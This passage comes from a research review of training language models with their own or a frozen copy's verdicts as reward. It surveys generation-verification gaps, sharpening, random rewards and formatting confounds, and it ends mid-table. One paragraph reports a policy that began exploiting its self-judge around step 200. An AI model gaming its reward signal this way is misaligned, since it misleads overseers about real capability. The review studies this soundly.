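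*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) puts the objection differently. It argues that training a model to match its own output provides no signal for improvement, so a self-improving system must evaluate changes by some other criterion. Self-judging uses the judge's verdict as that criterion. The policy assigns a probability to an answer given the question, while the judge assigns a probability to "correct" given the question and the answer. The same weights can therefore rank answers differently in the two roles. Experiments are needed to determine whether the judge's ranking is better.

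Novelty is not the right test either. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors self-training by how poorly a small model fitted to the previous round's text predicts the new round's text. In one run with majority-vote rewards, this measure reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, so it can be a useful warning. But a model that learns to give its most probable answer more often produces text that is easier to predict, which counts as a negative gain even if that answer is correct.

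### Sharpening what the model already knows

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that self-training creates no information. They argue that a model has knowledge that is hard to extract by ordinary sampling, and that training can make it accessible. They call this *sharpening*, which means shifting probability towards the answers that score highest on a self-reward computed from the base model.

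For their theorems they choose the simplest self-reward, the base model's fixed log-probability log πbase(y | x). With a KL penalty of strength β, the target is proportional to

πbase(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

so at β = 1, for example, training squares every probability and rescales.

A language model can have trouble finding its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, ten different endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. After B, one ending has probability 0.9, so that answer has probability 0.36. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and produces an answer one-sixth as probable as the best one. The model itself therefore has a gap between checking and producing, since computing the probability of a given answer is easy but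 finding the most probable answer is intractable in the worst case. Training closes this gap by doing the search in advance. Once the best answer has a probability above one half, picking the most likely token at each step is certain to find it.

Huang and colleagues prove that training can achieve this under certain assumptions. The base model must already give the best answer a reasonable probability. They measure this *coverage* by the average of 1/πbase(y* | x), where y* is the most probable answer, and show that in the worst case the number of samples needed grows in proportion to this average. If the best answer typically has a probability of one in a thousand, training needs a thousand times as many samples as it would if the model nearly always gave that answer. The model being trained must also be able to represent the sharpened distribution. For reinforcement learning, the best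 answer must be clearly more probable than its closest rival, since otherwise their rewards are almost the same. A version that deliberately explores unusual answers does not need good coverage, but it requires the family of possible models to have a convenient mathematical structure.

None of this shows that the most probable answer is correct, a separate assumption that Huang and colleagues tested by experiment. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one, which beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried. The results were mixed when compared with always choosing the most likely next token. Some weak models got worse with more samples, and one model lost accuracy because short answers have higher probabilities and leave less room for reasoning. Training Phi3.5-Mini, a small model, on its own most probable answers raised its accuracy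 by about 19% in relative terms on one mathematics benchmark and by about 2% on an easier one.

The Countdown group shows how sharpening can lower accuracy. Its four different answers occurred in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 : 1, and only the second and third were correct. If those shares are the base model's probabilities, sharpening at β = 1 changes the ratio to 16 : 4 : 1 : 1 and reduces accuracy from 38% to 23%. Filtering the original answers by the frozen judge's verdicts instead raises accuracy to 75%, because the judge rejects the most common wrong answer, which sharpening reinforces.

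Huang and colleagues point out that their general definition of sharpening includes a frozen judge, with its reply to a judging prompt as the self-reward. They didn't test that version, and their guarantees for training apply when the self-reward is based on log-probabilities. The theory is therefore a useful way to think about training with judging prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that such training works.

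Sharpening also can't supply answers that the model never gives. In Rad and colleagues' equation, accuracy stays at zero if it starts there, even with a perfect judge. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested self-training with an exact checker on small programs that transform text. The trained model improved with each round, but given enough attempts per problem, the base model overtook it. The loop made rare solutions common but didn't find new ones. Because the checker was already exact, better judging alone would not have helped it find them.

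### A simple judge narrows the search

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from a similar puzzle in training on human preferences. A developer with a set of preferred and rejected answers can train the policy on them directly or, as is usual, train a reward model on them first and use it to train the policy. The second method works better in practice, even though the reward model adds no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent equivalent sets of functions and training finds the exact optimum.

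The summarisation experiments compared direct training with training through a reward model, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser for both. In the reward-model method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. This method's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of direct training.

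After testing several explanations, Swamy and colleagues favour one based on simplicity. A rule for recognising a good summary may be much simpler than a procedure for writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules from less data. There may therefore be enough data to learn how to judge summaries even when there is too little to learn how to write them. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for some such rule, a far smaller set than all possible policies.

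If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. The advantage shrank to about one point when the summaries were only two words long. It vanished when they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference text, where a perfect judge would have to know the reference and could simply write it out. Both results fit the explanation, although changing the task so drastically may have changed other things too.

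The argument applies to a frozen judge only if ordinary pretraining, like the preference data here, taught the model a simple rule for judging more thoroughly than the complicated skill of producing. That is plausible for mathematics, where the training text contains many worked solutions and corrections, but Swamy and colleagues did not test it. Their reward models learned from new preference labels, which a frozen copy does not get. In their closest experiment, they filtered a trained policy's answers by a score computed from that policy's own probabilities. This improved the answers, though a separate reward model was much better at ranking them.

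Even where the assumption holds, Swamy and colleagues' explanation predicts that the benefit would vanish with unlimited data, because the data would then determine the best policy directly. A simple rule can also be wrong. If the judge has learned that good summaries are long, the search is just as narrow, but it leads to a policy that writes long summaries.

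## Evidence on whether models judge better than they produce

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a model writes answers and then judges them, with no training in between. The policy and its frozen judge are likewise the same model before the first update, so a gap between judging and producing in such a test is the gap that training can use at the start.

### Early comparisons

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's ability to answer a question, to detect whether an answer has a flaw, and to write a critique that points out the flaw. They trained five models of different capability on human demonstrations of all three tasks. Most of the answers were summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting.

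Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. Larger models could also use the critiques to improve the summaries, which small models could not. But there was no clear sign that the gap between models' written critiques and their yes/no detection of flaws narrowed as models grew. The researchers infer that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. If so, a judge's verdict may carry information that its written reasons leave out. The study is weaker evidence about frozen judges, because its models learned to judge from human examples and a frozen copy gets none.

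Pang and colleagues supported RLC, their frozen-judge method, by directly comparing how well models produce and judge sentences. They gave FLAN-T5 models four concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and asked for a sentence that used all of them to describe an everyday scene. People assessed the sentences. The researchers then gave the same model the concepts and a sentence, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the sentence met these requirements.

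| FLAN-T5 model | Producing | Judging | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million parameters | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| 11 billion | 60% | 66% | 60% |

The models score higher on judging than on producing at every size, and Pang and colleagues conclude that judging is the simpler task. But random guessing would get 50% on a yes/no question, so 42% is a poor score. Pang and colleagues don't explain exactly how they scored the verdicts. The last column gives the score for always choosing the more common verdict, assuming that each model judged the sentences it had written. On that assumption, the two smaller models would have done better by rejecting every sentence.

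A little algebra shows when such a comparison is informative. If a model is right with probability p, its share of correct verdicts on its own answers is

p · TPR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)

The judge's accuracy is greater than p exactly when it rejects more wrong answers than correct ones. If p is at least one half, this requires TPR to exceed FPR, and the 11-billion-parameter model's 66% implies a gap of about four points or more. If p is below one half, even a judge that rejects everything has accuracy above p, so the smallest model's 42% doesn't show whether its gap is positive. If that model accepted every correct sentence, filtering would raise the share of correct sentences from 27% to 32%, but if it accepted only half of them, filtering would lower the share to 23%.

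Another experiment by Pang and colleagues comes closer to measuring the gap. The model answered questions from 27 reasoning tasks, judged each answer, and tried again when it judged one incorrect. Average accuracy rose from 34.9% to 36.7%, with gains on 16 tasks and losses on seven. Rejecting answers at random shouldn't help, so the verdicts probably carried a little information.

### School mathematics

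Song and colleagues measured the gap between how well models judge answers and how well they produce them. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in GSM8K, a test of about 1,300 school math word problems, and MATH, a test of 5,000 harder math problems. The models were base models from seven families, with no further training to follow instructions.

Song and colleagues compared three ways of judging. In the first, the model immediately replied "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" was the score. In the second, it wrote a short justification and then gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the third, it compared answers two at a time in a knockout tournament.

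On GSM8K the gaps were mostly positive but modest. Keeping only the answers that scored at least 8 out of 10 raised Llama-2 70B's accuracy by 3.4 points from 48.4%, and Qwen-2 72B's by 2.1 points from 81.7%. No method raised any model's accuracy by more than 8 points.

The relative gap, which allows for the room left to improve, generally grew with model size, while the absolute gap showed no clear trend. With scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap was 1.6% for the Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 10% at 1.5 billion, 13.7% at 7 billion and 14.3% at 72 billion. Song and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable judging method, the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. In the Qwen-1.5 models, however, it fell from 6.9% at 4 billion parameters to 5.5% at 7 billion. Among models trained to follow instructions, only one of the three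 families they tested showed the growth.

Song and colleagues' claim that small models cannot improve themselves is too strong for their own data. The gap was only between about zero and 0.7 points when the three small models they give as examples wrote a justification first. But when they ranked the answers to each question by the probability of "Correct" and kept the top fifth, the smallest Qwen-2 model gained 3.4 points and Llama-2 7B gained 2.2. At least some small models can apparently tell their better answers from their worse ones without being able to write a useful assessment of them.

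But those probabilities are an inconsistent guide. The same rule lowered the score of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points. For the smallest Qwen-2 model, ranking answers within each question gave the gain of 3.4 points, but using a single cutoff of 0.8 for all questions gave a loss of 6.6. GRPO also compares answers to the same question, so the ranking result is more relevant to that kind of training.

The different ways of judging gave only weakly correlated results, so combining them is useful. For Qwen-2 7B, the best of three methods had a gap of 4.7 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it to 5.5. The size of the gap therefore depends on the prompt and the filtering rule as well as on the model. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, the gap was larger with a more capable judge and smaller with a more capable writer.

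### A contrary result on the same problems

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, concluded instead that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them. They tested 14 models, including Llama models of several sizes, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. Each model wrote several answers to a question, then saw them together and picked the one it judged best. The producing score is the quality of an answer drawn at random from that set, and the judging score is the quality of the answer picked. The difference between the two scores is a generation-verification gap for a judge that keeps a single answer.

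The models' picks were significantly better than random ones in only two of the comparisons. On average they were 0.8 percentage points worse in mathematics and 1 point worse on trivia. More worked examples in the prompt did not produce a consistent gain.

The two studies share five base models and the GSM8K test. The table compares, in percentage points, the gaps Song and colleagues found using scores and tournaments with those Jiang and colleagues found when models picked from a list.

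| Base model | Scores from 1 to 10 | Tournament | Pick from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | +0.3 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | +1.0 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | +3.4 | +5.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | +2.1 | +4.1 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | +2.6 | +2.0 | +1.1 |

For four of the five models, the two studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions. Both find next to nothing in the smaller Llama-2 models and a small gain in the two largest models. Much of the disagreement arises because Jiang and colleagues take "no gap" as their null hypothesis and test whether the data reject it. With 1,319 problems, even the 2.2-point gain of Llama-2 70B was not statistically significant, so their test could easily miss gaps of the size Song and colleagues report. A gain too small to establish in one such test might still be useful over thousands of training updates.

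The procedures also differ. Picking from a list means comparing several solutions in one long prompt, and Jiang and colleagues gave a model the score of its worst answer whenever it failed to make a valid choice. They report that the failure rate was usually under 5% and that scoring the answers separately made little difference. Neither detail obviously explains why the two studies found opposite effects for Llama-3 8B.

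The studies agree that capability matters. Jiang and colleagues found that the strongest models gained slightly on nearly every test, while weaker ones often did worse than chance. GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest, rose from 93.6% to 94.3% on GSM8K.

### How quickly the gap runs out

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the GSM8K answers that passed their own judging, and repeated the process. Each round's model judged its own answers, so the judge was live and changed between rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the large models as in the small ones. When they judged the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by the probability of "Correct", the gap was nearly gone after one round.

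Meanwhile, the answers became less varied. The chance of getting at least one correct answer rose for a few attempts but fell for many attempts. The model could no longer answer some questions that it had occasionally answered correctly before. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise rare correct answers, and that the model therefore settled on wrong ones.

Two further runs with the 7-billion-parameter model support this explanation. The loss of variety disappeared when ground truth replaced the judge, but remained with a fixed external judge, the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Keeping the judge fixed therefore does not prevent this loss if the judge consistently accepts some wrong answers.

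### Open-ended writing and exact constraints

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that a model's ability to produce text can exceed its ability to understand it. Its language experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and logical inference. The models wrote answers, which people judged, and in a separate test of judging they picked the correct answer from a set of candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse than people at judging. Both models showed this pattern on seven datasets.

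This claim compares models with people. If it is right, a person who writes as well as GPT-4 will judge better than GPT-4 does. That could be true even if GPT-4 judges better than it writes, as long as the difference is greater in people. The candidates were also mostly other people's answers, so the experiment doesn't measure whether a model judges its own answers better than it writes them.

Its most relevant finding is that GPT-4 chose the correct summary every time when the alternatives came from unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors, while people remained accurate. GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong summaries itself, from articles with up to two names or other details swapped, and people had written the correct ones. A preference for its own style may explain part of the drop.

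In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote passages and then answered multiple-choice questions about them. Both often answered wrongly, even when people had approved the passage. A judge that misreads a text is unlikely to assess it well, but answering questions about a passage is a different task from telling a good passage from a bad one.

Direct measurements on open-ended answers are few and show small effects. Jiang and colleagues found that letting models pick their best reply to an instruction lowered the average rating by 0.06 points on a ten-point scale. The test used only 160 replies, rated by GPT-4, so it could have missed a modest gain. Pang and colleagues had FLAN-T5-XL choose the better of two summaries or translations it had written. Its choices had correlations of 0.16 to 0.29 with standard measures of similarity to a reference text. That is better than chance, but those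 measures are rough guides to quality.

The evidence that models judge better than they produce looks stronger when the task has exact rules. An additional experiment in *The Generative AI Paradox* asked GPT-4 for text that met precise constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with particular words in third, seventh and tenth place. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them. As with the FLAN-T5 sentences, however, when a model usually fails to produce correct text, it can score well as a judge just by rejecting everything.

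Song and colleagues measured the gap directly on Sudoku, which avoids that problem. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of 4×4 puzzles, and keeping only the solutions it approved raised this to 25.8%. The same filtering raised Llama 3.1 70B from 1.7% to 7.2%. These relative improvements are far larger than any in mathematics. But Llama-2 70B's accuracy, already tiny, fell to zero, Llama-3 70B's fell by about half, and most smaller models gained nothing.

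Song and colleagues suggest as an explanation that most models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but hardly any checked Sudokus. If they are right, the gap between judging and producing depends on practice in checking as well as on how easy the task is to check in principle.

### Factual recall

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question has little to check its own attempts against. Song and colleagues tested self-judging on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Depending on the model, between 6% and 46% of the answers were correct, yet no model gained more than 0.8 points from judging its own answers, and some lost one or two. In this test they used only the immediate probability of "Correct", so the results don't show whether a written justification would have helped.

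Jiang and colleagues found more mixed results on trivia questions. Llama-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1, the only significant gains in their study. The average was negative, largely because Llama-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2%.

Two models outside the main comparison, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, did better still, with gains of 5.8 and 4.2 points on trivia and similar gains on truthfulness. Both learned in pretraining to fill in missing text, whereas most current language models learned only to predict what comes next. Jiang and colleagues suspect this difference matters but caution that the training data also differed. Pang and colleagues developed RLC on the same FLAN-T5 family, so its early success may not carry over to most current language models.

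*The Future of Facts*, by Davidson and colleagues, traces how a factual gap arises. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained models from four families on sentences stating them. In every family, the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and with enough training both abilities approached their ceiling in most models. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined slowly and then levelled off. A factual gap is therefore greatest for facts a model has half learned or half forgotten. If a model knows most of the facts in a test either well or not at all, the average gap will be small.

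When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both the old answer and the new one as correct. A frozen judge that did the same would reward outdated answers along with current ones.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, flagship models when the study appeared in May 2026, showed a similar pattern on questions about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They produced and judged answers well for facts that the web covers heavily, and badly for the most obscure ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong score 88% of the time.

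If GPT 5.4 rejected its own wrong answers equally often, filtering would raise its accuracy on those games from 50% to 87%. Song and colleagues found near-zero gaps on Natural Questions, but they used the models' own mistakes, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores. The source of the wrong answers can greatly affect the result. When Jiang and colleagues replaced models' wrong answers to trivia questions with correct answers to other questions, the models did far better at choosing answers than at producing them, although their knowledge had not changed.

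Davidson and colleagues' results on weekly music charts support the same conclusion. When asked whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, the models were worst at rejecting the song that had held that rank a week earlier or later. The most plausible errors were the easiest to miss, and a model's own errors are likely to be plausible. The disagreement about factual recall therefore comes largely from differences in method. Models can often recognise facts that they fail to recall, but this helps them much less when they judge their own answers.

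### Reasoning models

Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and many check their work along the way. Lu and colleagues tested what a separate judging step adds, using 37 models and nine tasks that ranged from mathematics and logic to factual knowledge. Models in the newest reasoning families they tested, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. These models gained more from an external judge, especially one from another family.

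This seems to contradict the finding that the relative gap grows with pretraining. Lu and colleagues point out that Song and colleagues studied older models, and they too found larger gains in older families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Their explanation is that a reasoning model has already used its ability to judge by the time it answers. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families.

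This is suggestive at best, because a model can write that it is checking its work without doing so. If the pattern holds, the models that are best at checking would have the least to learn from their own verdicts when trained with a frozen judge. Among the 21 models trained further after pretraining, better solvers did not gain more from judging themselves, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

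Across all pairings of solver and judge, judging helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, which is consistent with the small gaps found elsewhere on factual questions. But when models judged themselves, the gains were small on every task.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more encouraging. Three frontier models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, people marked each step as right or wrong, and each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. When most steps in a solution are correct, this shows that the judge tells right from wrong better than chance, but when most are wrong, a judge could get the same result by rejecting every step.

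The study also measures how well a judge assesses individual steps, which is different from how well it filters finished answers. A judge may find many faulty steps and still be unable to tell which of eight complete solutions is best, particularly if all eight contain the same error. It may also misjudge many steps and still correctly reject a solution, because finding one decisive mistake is enough.

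More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge. When Davidson and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, overall performance at judging facts hardly changed. OpenAI's models accepted more statements, both true and false. A judge that shifts in this way may keep the same overall score while rewarding more errors. The models mostly judged answers that the researchers had supplied, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would gain from filtering their own.

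## What training against a frozen copy has achieved

When models judge their own answers without any training, the gains are mostly a few percentage points. Reported gains from training on such judgements range from less than one point to about sixty. They vary partly because some judges are better than others. But some policies mainly learn to put their answers in the expected format, and some models improve under almost any reward, even a random one.

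### Twelve reasoning tasks

Pang and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-Large on twelve tasks from BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The tasks include working out who holds which object after a series of swaps and counting the animals in a list. They trained a separate model for each task, using the frozen judge's yes/no verdicts as the reward, and average accuracy rose from 31.2% to 37.1%. The table gives the averages for the other methods they tried on the same tasks.

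| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on ground truth | 43.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the frozen judge's verdicts (RLC) | 37.1% |
| Majority vote among 40 answers, no training | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on a GPT-2 reward model | 32.5% |
| One deterministic answer, no training | 31.2% |
| Best of several answers by self-evaluation, no training | 28.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own majority answers | 27.4% |

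Training on the frozen judge's verdicts produced a little under half the gain of training on ground truth. The gap was widest on two sets of yes/no questions, Web of Lies and Sports Understanding, where RLC reached about 53% and ground-truth training about 70%. A judge has little advantage on such questions, because deciding whether "yes" is correct is much the same problem as answering.

When the model picked the best of several answers, its choices were right only 28.4% of the time, yet training on rewards from the same model raised accuracy to 37.1%. One reason both can be true is that comparing 28.4% with 31.2% is unfair to the judge. The 31.2% is for the model's deterministic answer, while the judge had to choose among randomly sampled answers, which tend to be worse. Its choices may have been better than the average sample and still worse than the deterministic answer. Without the average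 accuracy of the samples, we can't tell whether the generation-verification gap was positive.

Training also gives random errors in the verdicts a chance to average out over thousands of updates, whereas they could spoil a single choice. And it can concentrate probability on the answers that the model gives most consistently, much as a majority vote does. A majority vote over 40 answers gained 4.3 points without a judge. RLC gained only 1.6 points more, although it needs just one answer at test time.

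Still, the verdicts probably carried some useful information, because neither concentrating probability on common answers nor reinforcement learning by itself was enough. Fine-tuning on majority answers made the model worse, and the same reinforcement learning with a reward model built on GPT-2, an older language model, gained only 1.3 points (in a single run).

The size of RLC's gain depends on the baseline. In Pang and colleagues' earlier test, where the model tried again after rejecting its own answer, average accuracy on these twelve tasks rose from 34.4% to 36.1%. If the same version of FLAN-T5 produced those answers, 6,000 training steps raised accuracy only one point higher than a single retry did.

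Little of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Pang and colleagues trained one model on five of the tasks together and tested it on five others. Average accuracy on the second five rose by 0.8 points, compared with 4.3 points from training on them directly.

### Puzzles, integrals and school mathematics

Simonds and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B improved by about 20% on Countdown whether its reward came from its frozen copy or from a program that checks answers perfectly. Its answers also grew longer at a similar rate in both cases. The frozen copy matched the program only with the most explicit of the four judging prompts they tried. With the three looser prompts, the trained model ended with poor true scores.

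He and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, using 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing. Each model graded its own solutions, but the description doesn't specify whether the grader used frozen or current weights. Self-grading made both models more accurate than a reward for confidence did.

Around step 200, the judge's verdicts agreed with ground truth less often, as the policy began to exploit the judge. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50%, while the policy's true accuracy kept rising. He and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the model was really learning to solve the puzzles. The rise in true accuracy supports this, but the recovery adds little evidence. A judge that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the policy, so its agreement with ground truth rises whenever the policy improves.

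A version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions did better still, rising from above 60% to over 80% with either of two judging prompts. The base model learned with only one of them and failed with the other, which was adapted from a prompt by Simonds and colleagues. As an example of training on self-verification, He and colleagues also cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though they note that its implementation differs from theirs.

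Simonds and colleagues then tried a harder task, the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a competition for university students. The exam has 20 integrals, and most participants score between 15% and 30%. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote 9,000 variants of the exam's problems and practised on them, with its frozen copy as judge. Its exam score rose by 8 points to 43%, one point above GPT-4o, and then levelled off, probably because of the judge's limitations. The 8-point gain amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers. Because the model practised on variants of the test problems, the gain is also weaker evidence of general skill at integration than it would be after practice on unrelated problems.

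The largest reported gain is on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own verdicts, using the single question "Is the answer correct?". Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with ground truth, and six runs gave similar results. The judge in these runs was live, meaning it changed as the model trained, but using a frozen copy made little difference when they tried it, so the result is relevant to frozen judges too.

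### How much of the gain is formatting

Rentschler and Roberts trained for a single pass through the questions, and a model is unlikely to learn that much mathematics so quickly. More likely, it could already solve many of the problems. Their scoring program counts an answer as correct only if the model puts it in a box, using mathematical markup. A base model has had little practice in following such instructions, so it may solve a problem and still score zero. Their judge also marks a response incorrect if it can't find the answer, so training rewards the format directly. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the 60-point gain came from better mathematics and how much from boxing answers.

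The test prompt can also make the starting score too low. Chat models use a template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that adding the official template sharply reduces the accuracy of Qwen's base models on mathematics. Training that only adapts such a model to the template will look like progress in mathematics.

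Simonds and colleagues handled formatting errors more carefully. On a set of simpler integrals, Qwen 2.5 7B started with a low score mainly because the checking program couldn't read its answers. Its accuracy was 54% after allowing for formatting errors. They therefore graded the final Integration Bee answers by hand and accepted correct solutions even if they were in the wrong format. The 8-point gain is much smaller than the one on GSM8K, but it is better evidence that the model improved at mathematics.

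Some of RLC's gains probably came from formatting as well. Pang and colleagues report that their method improved models of every size they tried, including the 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5-Small. On questions about three shuffled objects, this model's score rose from 2.4% to 8%. Guessing among the three options would score about 33%, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer, even after training. Similarly, FLAN-T5-Large rose from 43.6% to 52.9% on Web of Lies, from slightly below guessing to slightly above.

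A more lenient scoring program would reduce these effects. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes one in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the answer to a multiple-choice question isn't in the expected place, the code looks for a letter elsewhere in the text. An untrained model then gets credit for more of its correct answers, and training has less formatting to correct.

### Improvement under random rewards

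A 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, tested training on rewards that contain no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for ground-truth rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the MATH-500 experiment with the same Qwen model and a Llama model and found the same contrast between the two.

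The result is puzzling because random rewards should cancel out. If the reward is a coin toss, the advantage A is independent of the answer, so the average update is

E[ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) ] = E[A] · E[ ∇θ log πθ(y | x) ] = 0

The improvement must therefore come from something other than the basic update rule's average effect. *Checking the Checkers* reports three explanations. One is that clipping, which limits how much a batch can change the policy, may reinforce habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

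Contamination could also explain why Qwen models gain from random rewards. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The effect of clipping seems too small to explain the gains, and some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards, so the remaining explanation is that strong models improve more easily.

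*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random updates sometimes reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 model trained on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

These findings weaken a common argument for self-judging. If random rewards can produce roughly three quarters of the gain from ground truth, a judge could come close to ground truth even if its verdicts contained little information. This is a particular concern for Rentschler and Roberts' result, which combines a Qwen model with a benchmark older than the model. The random-reward experiments used a different model from their Qwen3-4B-Base, but a close relative of theirs shows a similar effect. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by rewarding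 it for giving its most common answer to 32 problems, even though that answer was almost always wrong. Its scores on two other sets of competition problems still rose.

Other experiments show that the content of the reward can matter a great deal. On Countdown, Simonds and colleagues got good results with one judging prompt and poor results with three others, using the same model and puzzles. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* offers a better comparison, training Qwen3.5-9B with several rewards on four tasks: recognising people's intentions (IntentQA), sentiment (MOSEI) and humour (UR-FUNNY), and respecting a user's preferences (PrefEval). The table shows the changes in score, in points, averaged over three runs.

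| Reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the policy's answers | +1.5 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Frozen judge's direct verdict | +2.1 | +2.5 | −2.7 | +2.0 |
| Small comparative tests by the frozen copy | +3.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +30.7 |

Every run started from the same model, so the differences must come mainly from the rewards. Training on direct verdicts raised scores by one point on average and made the model worse at humour. Using the same frozen copy to run comparative tests raised scores far more, as expected from the earlier finding that these tests make its verdicts more accurate.

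The gain on PrefEval is much larger than the others. Rewards based on written criteria also raised scores there, by 11 to 12 points. The untrained model may already have been able to respect preferences but often failed to, in which case any reward that draws attention to them would help a lot.

### Dialogue, summaries and advice

Researchers usually measure progress on open-ended tasks by asking people or another model which of two answers is better. The dialogue experiment by Lee and colleagues is the clearest test of a frozen copy that used human raters. The policy and the judge started as the same checkpoint of PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. The judge assigned a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average score weighted by those probabilities. Raters preferred the trained policy to the initial one 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement.

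That is at least as good as the 64% for human labels and the 63% for a much larger model's labels. But the policies trained on those labels learned from a separate reward model, which may have put them at a disadvantage. On summaries, Lee and colleagues used the same small model both to score outputs directly and to label data for a reward model, and raters preferred the policy trained on the direct scores 60% of the time.

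Pang and colleagues also trained FLAN-T5 to summarise news articles. Its BERTScore, a rough measure of how close a summary is to a human-written one, rose slightly, from 0.886 to 0.899.

Written criteria can make the judge's task much easier. *Grad2Reward* uses datasets of medical and scientific questions in which each question has its own rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. A frozen copy of the policy decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The method then divides the reward among the tokens of the answer according to their influence on the verdict. To estimate the influence of token t, it multiplies the token's embedding e_t, the vector that represents it inside the judge, by the gradient of the verdict's log-probability:

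b_t = e_t · ∇ log p(verdict), with r_t = r · exp(b_t/τ) / Σk exp(b_k/τ)

Here r is the reward for the whole answer, r_t is the share that goes to token t, and τ controls how unevenly the method divides the reward. The table shows average scores on four test sets, as graded by Qwen3-30B, a stronger model.

| Policy | Before training | One reward per answer | Reward divided among tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
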